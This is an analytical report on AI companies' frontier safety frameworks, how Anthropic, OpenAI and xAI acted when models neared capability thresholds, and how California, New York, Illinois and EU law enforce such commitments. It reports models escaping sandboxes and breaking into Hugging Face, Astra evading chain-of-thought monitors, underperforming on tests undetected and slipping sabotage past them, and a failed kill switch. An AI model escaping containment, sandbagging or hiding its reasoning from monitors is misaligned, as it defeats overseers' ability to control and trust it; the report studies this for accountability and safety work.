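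If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic must match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and must delay until it can. This duty doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make a strong safety argument.

Appendix A also requires Anthropic to make a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better than Anthropic's and no more expensive to implement, but it does not necessarily require a delay.

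Neither delay clause applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation that worries Anthropic most. The company may still pause voluntarily, and version 3.1 made this explicit.

### Which conditional promises remain

| Condition | Promise | What would break it | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months have passed since the last Risk Report | Publish another | Missing the date | Yes |
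| Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has analysed publicly | Publish an analysis of that model's risks | Releasing the model without one | Mostly, though Anthropic decides what is "significant" |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater misalignment or research risks than any it has analysed publicly | Publish an analysis within 30 days | Missing the deadline | Only if the determination becomes public |
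| A significantly redacted report covers a highly capable model | Complete a full external review | Not completing one | Yes, if Anthropic admits that both conditions hold |
| Other companies' risks play a major role in the decision to continue | Get approval from the board and the Trust | Continuing with only executives' approval | Probably not |
| Anthropic has clear evidence of a lead with a highly capable model | Contain the risk, or delay | Continuing without a strong argument while it still believes it has a significant lead | Probably not |
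| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Match them, or delay | Continuing with a highly capable model while knowingly below their standard | Probably not |

The dates are easy to check. The first Risk Report came out in February 2026 and the second on 14 August, within the six-month limit. The August report assessed models as of 15 July, 30 days before publication. The third is due by mid-February 2027.

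The classifier gap is harder to judge. Once a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with the description or report noteworthy deviations. Anthropic disclosed the gap, so it appears to have followed that rule. But it had also said it would maintain its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers. A reader could reasonably call the gap a breach, and Anthropic could answer that the statement appears in a table that only summarises other documents.

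### The case against version 3

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the change "broke promises that many people relied upon when making important decisions". Someone might have taken a job at Anthropic because of them, for example. Karnofsky's reply that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy is accurate, but it does not fully answer this complaint, because in 2023 Anthropic itself presented the commitment to pause as the policy's most notable part. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index also criticised the change.

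Mowshowitz has become more positive about what replaced the promise. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), he admits he was wrong to be sceptical of Risk Reports, because Anthropic volunteered a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He makes this conditional on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst. A company can publish something useful after breaking an important promise, so his two judgements are compatible.

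GovAI gives version 3.0 a mixed verdict, and notes that frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's complaint that consensus did not form is therefore only partly right. Other companies and lawmakers adopted the idea of a framework, but they did not agree on a common rule that would make every company stop at the same point.

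### Does a published argument bind more than a trigger?

Outside review has made Anthropic's arguments more accurate, and perhaps more honest. When METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of newer evidence, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. Even if METR had rejected the conclusion, the policy would not have required Anthropic to withdraw the model.

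The August report was a closer call. Anthropic said publicly that its research had accelerated by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version included the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", and METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk was low but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra, who was giving her own opinion and had not seen the private report, concluded from METR's broader study that the threshold "has already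 been crossed".

Without METR, the public would have known only that the factor was below two. With a trigger alone, neither a factor of 1.97 nor one of 1.2 would have had any consequence.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Two days later, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement, and it notes that Anthropic does not identify the models in the filing or say how much acceleration it expects from them.

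Version 2.2 had a similar threshold for dramatic acceleration, and crossing it would have required security able to stop state-level thieves. If that version had still been in force, Anthropic would have had to provide that security, stop, or publicly change its policy. Version 3.4 did not force that choice. It is also unclear whether the mandatory external review now applies, because the rule refers to a highly capable *model*. Anthropic's conclusion was about its overall pace, and in the system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it judged that the model had not met the threshold.

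The stated trigger therefore constrained Anthropic's actions more while it lasted, but it also gave the company a strong reason to find that it had not crossed the threshold, or to define the threshold more narrowly. Under version 3.4, admitting that it has crossed a threshold has much milder consequences, which may be why Anthropic could do so based on a forecast. Risk Reports and outside review put more pressure on what the company discloses, but little direct pressure on what it builds unless embarrassment, employees or regulators add it.

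Anthropic could combine the two by attaching a required action to a reviewer's finding. For example, it could promise not to release a more capable model until any reviewer's finding of inadequate evidence was resolved. The reviewer would then need protection from commercial pressure, since a single finding could delay a product.

Anthropic has shown that it will sometimes hold back without such a rule. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause did not cover development, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic's policy did not oblige it to pause unless it had the evidence about competitors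 that Appendix A requires, and the policy sets no condition for ending a voluntary pause.

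## What have companies done when a model reached a threshold?

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 each strengthened their safeguards before they had established that a new model was over a threshold, then released the model. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 under a draft framework that did not cover it. All three companies judged their own models and changed their rules, or announced that they would, around the time of the decision.

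### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, eight days after version 2.2 of its policy. Anthropic summarised the rule as requiring the ASL-3 standards if a model had reached the relevant capability threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

Anthropic did not know whether Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold for help with weapons. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but had warned that a later model might. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

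By Anthropic's own summary, its policy required ASL-3 protections for Opus 4 if the company could not place the model safely below the threshold. Yet Anthropic called its decision to apply them proactive, and said the policy allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure a model needed. The difference affects when the protections can end. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold, but the rule required it to show that the model was well below the threshold.

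Anthropic deliberately aimed its misuse safeguards at universal jailbreaks, which reliably get a model to give extended help with CBRN weapons, and did not try to block single facts that anyone can look up. The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and planned to train new classifiers on the results. It expected the first version to be imperfect. The eleven-month gap it disclosed in August 2026 was in classifiers for the same kind of request.

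Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. A less common control limited how fast data could leave the company's secure systems, which slows theft because the weights are so large. To take invented numbers, if the weights filled a terabyte and a thief could send out only a megabyte per second without raising an alarm, the theft would take more than eleven days. Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to lower them over time.

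### Anthropic's rule changes before the release

Version 2.2 amended a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. By the time Opus 4 came out, the standard therefore did not cover a highly skilled employee who wanted to steal the weights for money without any government involvement.

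Anthropic called this a minor revision and described the change in its public log without giving a reason. It may have had a good one, since a skilled employee who already works with the weights is very hard to stop. But the timing makes it unclear whether Anthropic could have met the older standard. Perhaps it could, but did not want to keep up the effort or expense. If it could not, then without the amendment it would have had to delay Opus 4 or break its policy. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing an assessment of its security against the older standard.

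The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised a different change on the day of the release, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including the tests that would warn of ASL-4 capabilities. By May 2025 it had published general capability thresholds for ASL-4, but not the detailed warning tests.

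An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The spokesperson also disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, saying that the board must approve each change in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

As a commenter on Lovely's article pointed out, Anthropic had recorded the change in a log at the end of the policy document. But the company's web page mentioned only the replacement, a commitment to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Someone who read only that page would not have learned that Anthropic had dropped the earlier commitment. Lovely's complaint about visibility is therefore fair, although "quietly" is a little strong.

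### OpenAI and Astra

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest test so far of a clause that requires a company to halt development, the rule for Critical models in version 2 of the Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before.

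| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out the Critical level, and paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training, kept its largest planned run on hold and announced changes to the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release |
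| 3 September | Released Astra |
| 20 September to 1 October | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| 28 September | Published early guidelines for safety cases |
| 18 November | Described its safeguards from training to deployment |

### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI halted part of its work on Astra. Work could continue if it met the stricter requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of workloads were still paused. It was moving safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

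Version 2 applies its Critical requirements when a model "reaches" the threshold. On 7 August, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out, so it acted before Version 2 required it to. If the clause did apply, "halt further development" seems to require stopping more than the work that failed the new security rules. But OpenAI can end a halt by specifying adequate safeguards, and it announced stricter controls the same day, so the compulsory halt could have ended immediately.

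The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a passage in OpenAI's 1 September post. It says safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. The safeguards must also rapidly detect and contain dangerous actions the model takes on its own. OpenAI gave no passing score for either requirement. It published them four days after it restarted the large training run, so outsiders could not check beforehand whether the conditions for restarting were adequate.

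The two-week pause had a different cause. In July, an unreleased research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, while it strengthened its research environments. The pause covered some of Astra's training, but Astra was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI had rated Sol High, which is below Critical. If the research model was no more capable than Sol, the pause followed an incident with a model that was also below Critical, and no capability threshold would have required the pause. Version 2 has no trigger for a model that escapes its test environment.

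### The evidence that Astra was Critical

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol while producing far less text. It also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

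Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

OpenAI's threshold refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", but the published examples cover very few. Browsers and operating systems are among the best-defended software, so it is reasonable to infer that the result extends to other systems, though the examples don't show this directly. OpenAI could have demanded more examples to avoid the Critical label. It instead accepted the label and the duties that came with it, which is some evidence that self-assessment does not always favour the company.

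### The conditions of release

OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming the level. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for the most advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems.

For other users, OpenAI relied on several protections. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for Sol. These figures do not measure the effect of separate classifiers or later account investigations, which an attacker would also have to avoid. OpenAI also made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

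Monitors also check the model's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. If they flag an action in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may have to review it before the task continues. In software that uses Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that these checks may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

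The monitors are there mainly in case Astra itself misbehaves. OpenAI tested for this by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving the surrounding security systems as bait. Without its normal safeguards, Sol went after the bait in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

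Monitoring may be the weakest of these protections. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got acts of sabotage past them.

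OpenAI points out that it had instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Both points are relevant, but monitoring and alignment tests are not independent safeguards. Monitoring is supposed to help if the alignment tests were wrong, and good results on those tests are less reassuring when the model can hide what it is doing during a test.

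OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Because that phrase has no numerical definition, an outsider could disagree with the conclusion but could not show that the release broke the framework.

### A second pause and the missed half hour

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was meant to block access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

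Under OpenAI's August rule, its teams had to pause an activity unless they could dismiss a top-priority alert within 30 minutes. Unauthorised internet access would seem to warrant such an alert, and if it triggered one, OpenAI missed its deadline by about two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch had failed. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent network layers.

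This was a failure, but the exact wording of the August rule was useful. The rule set a deadline, so readers of OpenAI's later account could compare the company's response with its promise.

OpenAI has since built a central system for stopping research jobs. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also halts it if the system itself fails. This should fix the problem of a stop switch that does not work, but it won't help if staff take two hours to decide whether to use it.

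### From training runs to public release

During the September pause, OpenAI published its first guidelines for safety cases in training. It wrote that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents. OpenAI hopes the documents will eventually become full safety cases, but calls this "an aspirational north star". The phrase "should be required" expresses a view of good practice, which is weaker than a promise that no run will continue without the documents.

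The November account describes three stages a model goes through. OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation, without an internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
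| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI depends on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm at that stage. To test the isolation, it has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. It also monitors everything its frontier models do in research and internal use. The risk rises a lot when staff start using a model, because a model that can change the company's code could affect the systems meant to control it. Before staff use a model, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor.

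These practices fill a gap in version 2, which applies its full development safeguards only to Critical models. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI will also stop training or withhold a release if the evidence of safety does not meet its standard. This works as a pause clause and could apply to a model below the Critical level, but OpenAI decides whether the evidence is good enough.

### Grok 4 and the limits that disappeared

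xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, but strictly speaking, no threshold applied to the model, because the company's February draft framework excluded models already in development.

The best models of February already exceeded the draft's proposed limits on both virology and hacking scores. A leading model released five months later would probably have exceeded them too, unless its safeguards stopped it from answering, but nobody outside xAI could tell because the company did not publish its internal test results.

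The August framework replaced both limits with the cap on answers to restricted queries. The rationale is sensible, since users can only misuse the help a model gives them. But an answer rate does not show how much harm the model could do if someone removed the safeguards or stole the weights. The change removed the figures outsiders could have used to ask whether Grok 4's underlying abilities had crossed a threshold.

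Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, xAI never said publicly whether it had found or ruled out a dangerous level of capability before the release. The case therefore shows little about how xAI responds to a threshold, but it does show that a company can publish a framework and still release its next major model without having to apply it.

### What the cases have in common

Anthropic and OpenAI explained why they acted in almost the same words, saying they could not rule the capability out. Karnofsky had recommended acting on this kind of doubt, and it is encouraging that both companies did so with important products.

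Neither company had to give up much, however. Anthropic added filters and security to its model but still released it, and OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning. Neither case shows what a company would do if the required safeguards took a year to build. Preparation also made a difference. Anthropic had published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards seven months before it needed them, while OpenAI had no Critical standard ready when Astra arrived.

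The companies themselves made the final judgements about whether a model was dangerous enough to need more protection and whether that protection was enough for release. OpenAI announced both conclusions about Astra in the same post, so the public learned that the model was Critical only after OpenAI had decided whether its safeguards were sufficient. If the public had known earlier, outside criticism might have influenced that decision.

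A company can also honestly misjudge a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the July break-in. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic narrowed its security standard just before a release that depended on it, but not every rule change weakened the rules. OpenAI added monitoring and isolation requirements in response to an incident, although it released Astra before finishing the promised rewrite. xAI replaced limits on capability with limits on behaviour. Changes made under pressure can reflect what a company has learned, but they also let the company adjust the rule to suit the model.

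A company could reduce that problem by naming, at the start of a training run, the version of the framework that will apply to the model. Later changes that made the framework stricter could take effect immediately, while those that weakened it would wait for the next model. Anthropic's May 2025 change to the footnote would then have applied only to models after Opus 4, while OpenAI's new monitoring could still have covered Astra from the day it was ready.

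## Who can check that a commitment was kept, and what follows if it was not?

The company's own account is usually the first evidence of whether it kept a commitment. Outsiders can compare that account with the framework, and some companies now let evaluators see unpublished material. Employees can also report a breach. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked little more than criticism, but in California the Attorney General can now sue.

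### What public documents can show

An older set of promises shows roughly how much outsiders can check from public documents alone. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored sixteen companies on eight voluntary commitments, covering areas such as red-teaming, protecting model weights and watermarking. Fifteen of the companies made the commitments in 2023, and Apple made them in 2024.

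The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team then settled any differences.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure fits its other results, since three companies earned two of the three points and two others apparently earned one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

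A score of zero does not prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had not promised to publish most of this information and have good reasons to keep some security practices secret. A high score can also mean very little. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they made no audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

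The two scorers initially agreed on 75.6% of the combinations, but they would have agreed on about half by guessing, because they awarded about half of the points. Wang and colleagues say that the commitments' ambiguous wording was a main source of disagreement. They recommend that companies state each commitment's goal and what evidence would show that they had met it, and that companies report on their progress, for example after six months.

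### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR the kind of access its employees have, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the team's six members get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues.

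METR publishes its own assessments, and Anthropic has given up the right to block them. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe the redactions in general terms and say whether it thinks they were justified.

Anthropic had broader redaction rights over METR's October assessment of research acceleration and could remove any non-public information. Anthropic said its heavy redactions were meant to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR partly made up for the redactions by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can see roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR that the missing evidence supports the conclusions.

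OpenAI announced a similar programme in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each with an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The redactions could cover much more than Anthropic's fixed categories, depending on how the agreements define "confidential".

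Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators station in the largest banks. The access may be similar, but a bank examiner works for an authority that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish what it finds. METR also depends on Anthropic for access, because no state law now in force requires a company to give access to outsiders.

### What California's law adds

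California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, places most of its duties on "large frontier developers" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, archived by AGORA). These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. These include its capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally. The company must also:

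- publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model, along with the extent of any outside evaluation and the other steps it took to follow the framework;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
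- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its compliance with the framework.

The law doesn't penalise a false statement that the company made reasonably and in good faith. It has no such exception for failing to follow the framework, though the penalty depends on how severe the violation was. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. An earlier version of the bill had a maximum of $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

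The rule on changes helps with unexplained revisions such as xAI's in June 2026. If xAI is a large frontier developer and that text is its framework under the law, dropping the numerical limits looks like a material change, and xAI had to publish a justification by 30 July, though it could have done so in a separate document. But a company still seems free to adopt a weaker rule, release a model under it and tell the public up to 30 days later.

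### How California would learn of a breach

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

Employees may be the best source of evidence about commitments that leave no public trace. If Amazon's testers never sent senior leadership the reports that its framework requires, one of them could tell the Attorney General. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If such an employee shows that their disclosure contributed to, say, a dismissal,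 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Legislators removed contractors from these protections. Employees in other roles must rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

The public sees little of what the state receives, because incident reports, employee reports and the summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the state must publish anonymised, aggregated information about incidents and employee reports.

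The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed how narrowly California's AI safety law defines an incident. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not have to notify the state, because the law covers only incidents that cause injury, death or catastrophic harm and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, considers it a mistake that the law did not cover the hack.

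The text is a little broader than KQED's summary. It also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if no one is hurt, as long as this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies only to an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would escape. One could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the break-in. But the techniques must be "deceptive", and a model that exploits a software flaw to reach the internet has not necessarily deceived anyone.

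In August, OpenAI called for the law to go further, a year after lobbying against the bill. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who says stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*). He does not appear to have announced any case under SB 53 by early December.

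### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois largely copied California's law, with some important differences. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
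|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Signed in July; framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the company "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same topics | How it "approaches" the same topics |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
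| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Most of the other duties in Illinois start in January 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

When New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended law still leaves much undefined, but it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services that can write more detailed rules and require further reports. New York also dropped an audit requirement it had passed, after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry, according to NYU Stern Center for Business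 and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

Illinois kept its audit requirement. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents and must report whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess its internal controls. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

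An auditor could find out whether Amazon's testers had sent their reports, but would find it much harder to decide whether OpenAI had "sufficiently minimized" a risk. Audits will therefore be most useful when a commitment is exact but the public can't see whether it was kept.

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, and companies that sign it use it to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. Signatories need not publish their whole frameworks. OpenAI, for example, publishes a summary. The company records its risk assessments in a Model Report and decides at least every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs updating. It promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not adhered to the Code.

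The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allowed the European Commission to fine developers of general-purpose models from August 2026. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, that would be $300 million, or 300 times California's limit for one violation. The fine would be for breaking the Act, since the Code is voluntary.

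The state laws may not last in their present form. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. CSIS also sees an emerging consensus that regulation should centre on published frameworks, so the duty to publish one may outlast any particular state's law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

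The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 depended on how to read one condition in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and treated it as its first model with High ability in cybersecurity, though it wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold.

A High rating in cybersecurity requires safeguards against both misuse and the model's own misbehaviour. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misbehaviour (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

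OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra safeguards are necessary only if High hacking ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had explained this in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

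If the safeguards were missing, as the Midas Project alleged, the choice of reading decides whether there was a breach:

| Does the model have long-range autonomy? | High hacking ability is enough | Autonomy is also necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Breach | Breach |
| No | Breach | No breach |
| Uncertain | Breach | Depends on who gets the benefit of the doubt |

The bottom row seems closest to the facts. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in its tests, and that its experts agreed. But it also said it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

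OpenAI treated its two uncertainties differently. It could not establish that the model had High hacking ability, but it cautiously assumed that the model did, which triggered some safeguards. It also could not measure autonomy definitively, but it made the less cautious assumption that the model fell short of the threshold, which removed the need for other safeguards. Applying the same rule for doubtful cases to both conditions would have prevented this inconsistency.

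The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI put its clarification in the model's safety report instead of amending the framework. An amendment would have been easier to find, and SB 53 would have required OpenAI to publish a justification if the change was material.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Without a ruling, it is unclear how much weight a company's own reading of its framework carries. Companies would gain from ambiguity if a court accepted any plausible reading, but they would have a strong reason to write more clearly or promise less if it held them to the strictest one.

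### Why OpenAI now has two frameworks

In February, Nolan described the commitments in the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which states, "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law. The same document is OpenAI's public summary under the European Code.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Frontier Governance Framework |
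|---|---|---|
| Role | OpenAI's own approach, including practices beyond the law | Compliance with California's law and the European Code |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | CBRN; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
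| High hacking ability (tier 2 in the second document) | Specified kinds of safeguards, including some against misalignment | "Appropriate" safeguards |
| Critical hacking ability (tier 3) | Halt development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard | No deployment while the remaining risk is above acceptable levels, and no explicit halt to development |
| Competitor clause | Yes | No |

OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is also meant to advance the science of managing severe risks, so it may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal computing thresholds. These are sensible reasons for a separate document. Anthropic has divided its documents similarly.

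The division also affects what the state can enforce. The governance framework covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk, but OpenAI's clearest promise to stop is in the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI kept developing a Critical model without specifying the safeguards, it would violate the Preparedness Framework, but much less clearly the governance framework, which is the document it has designated for California.

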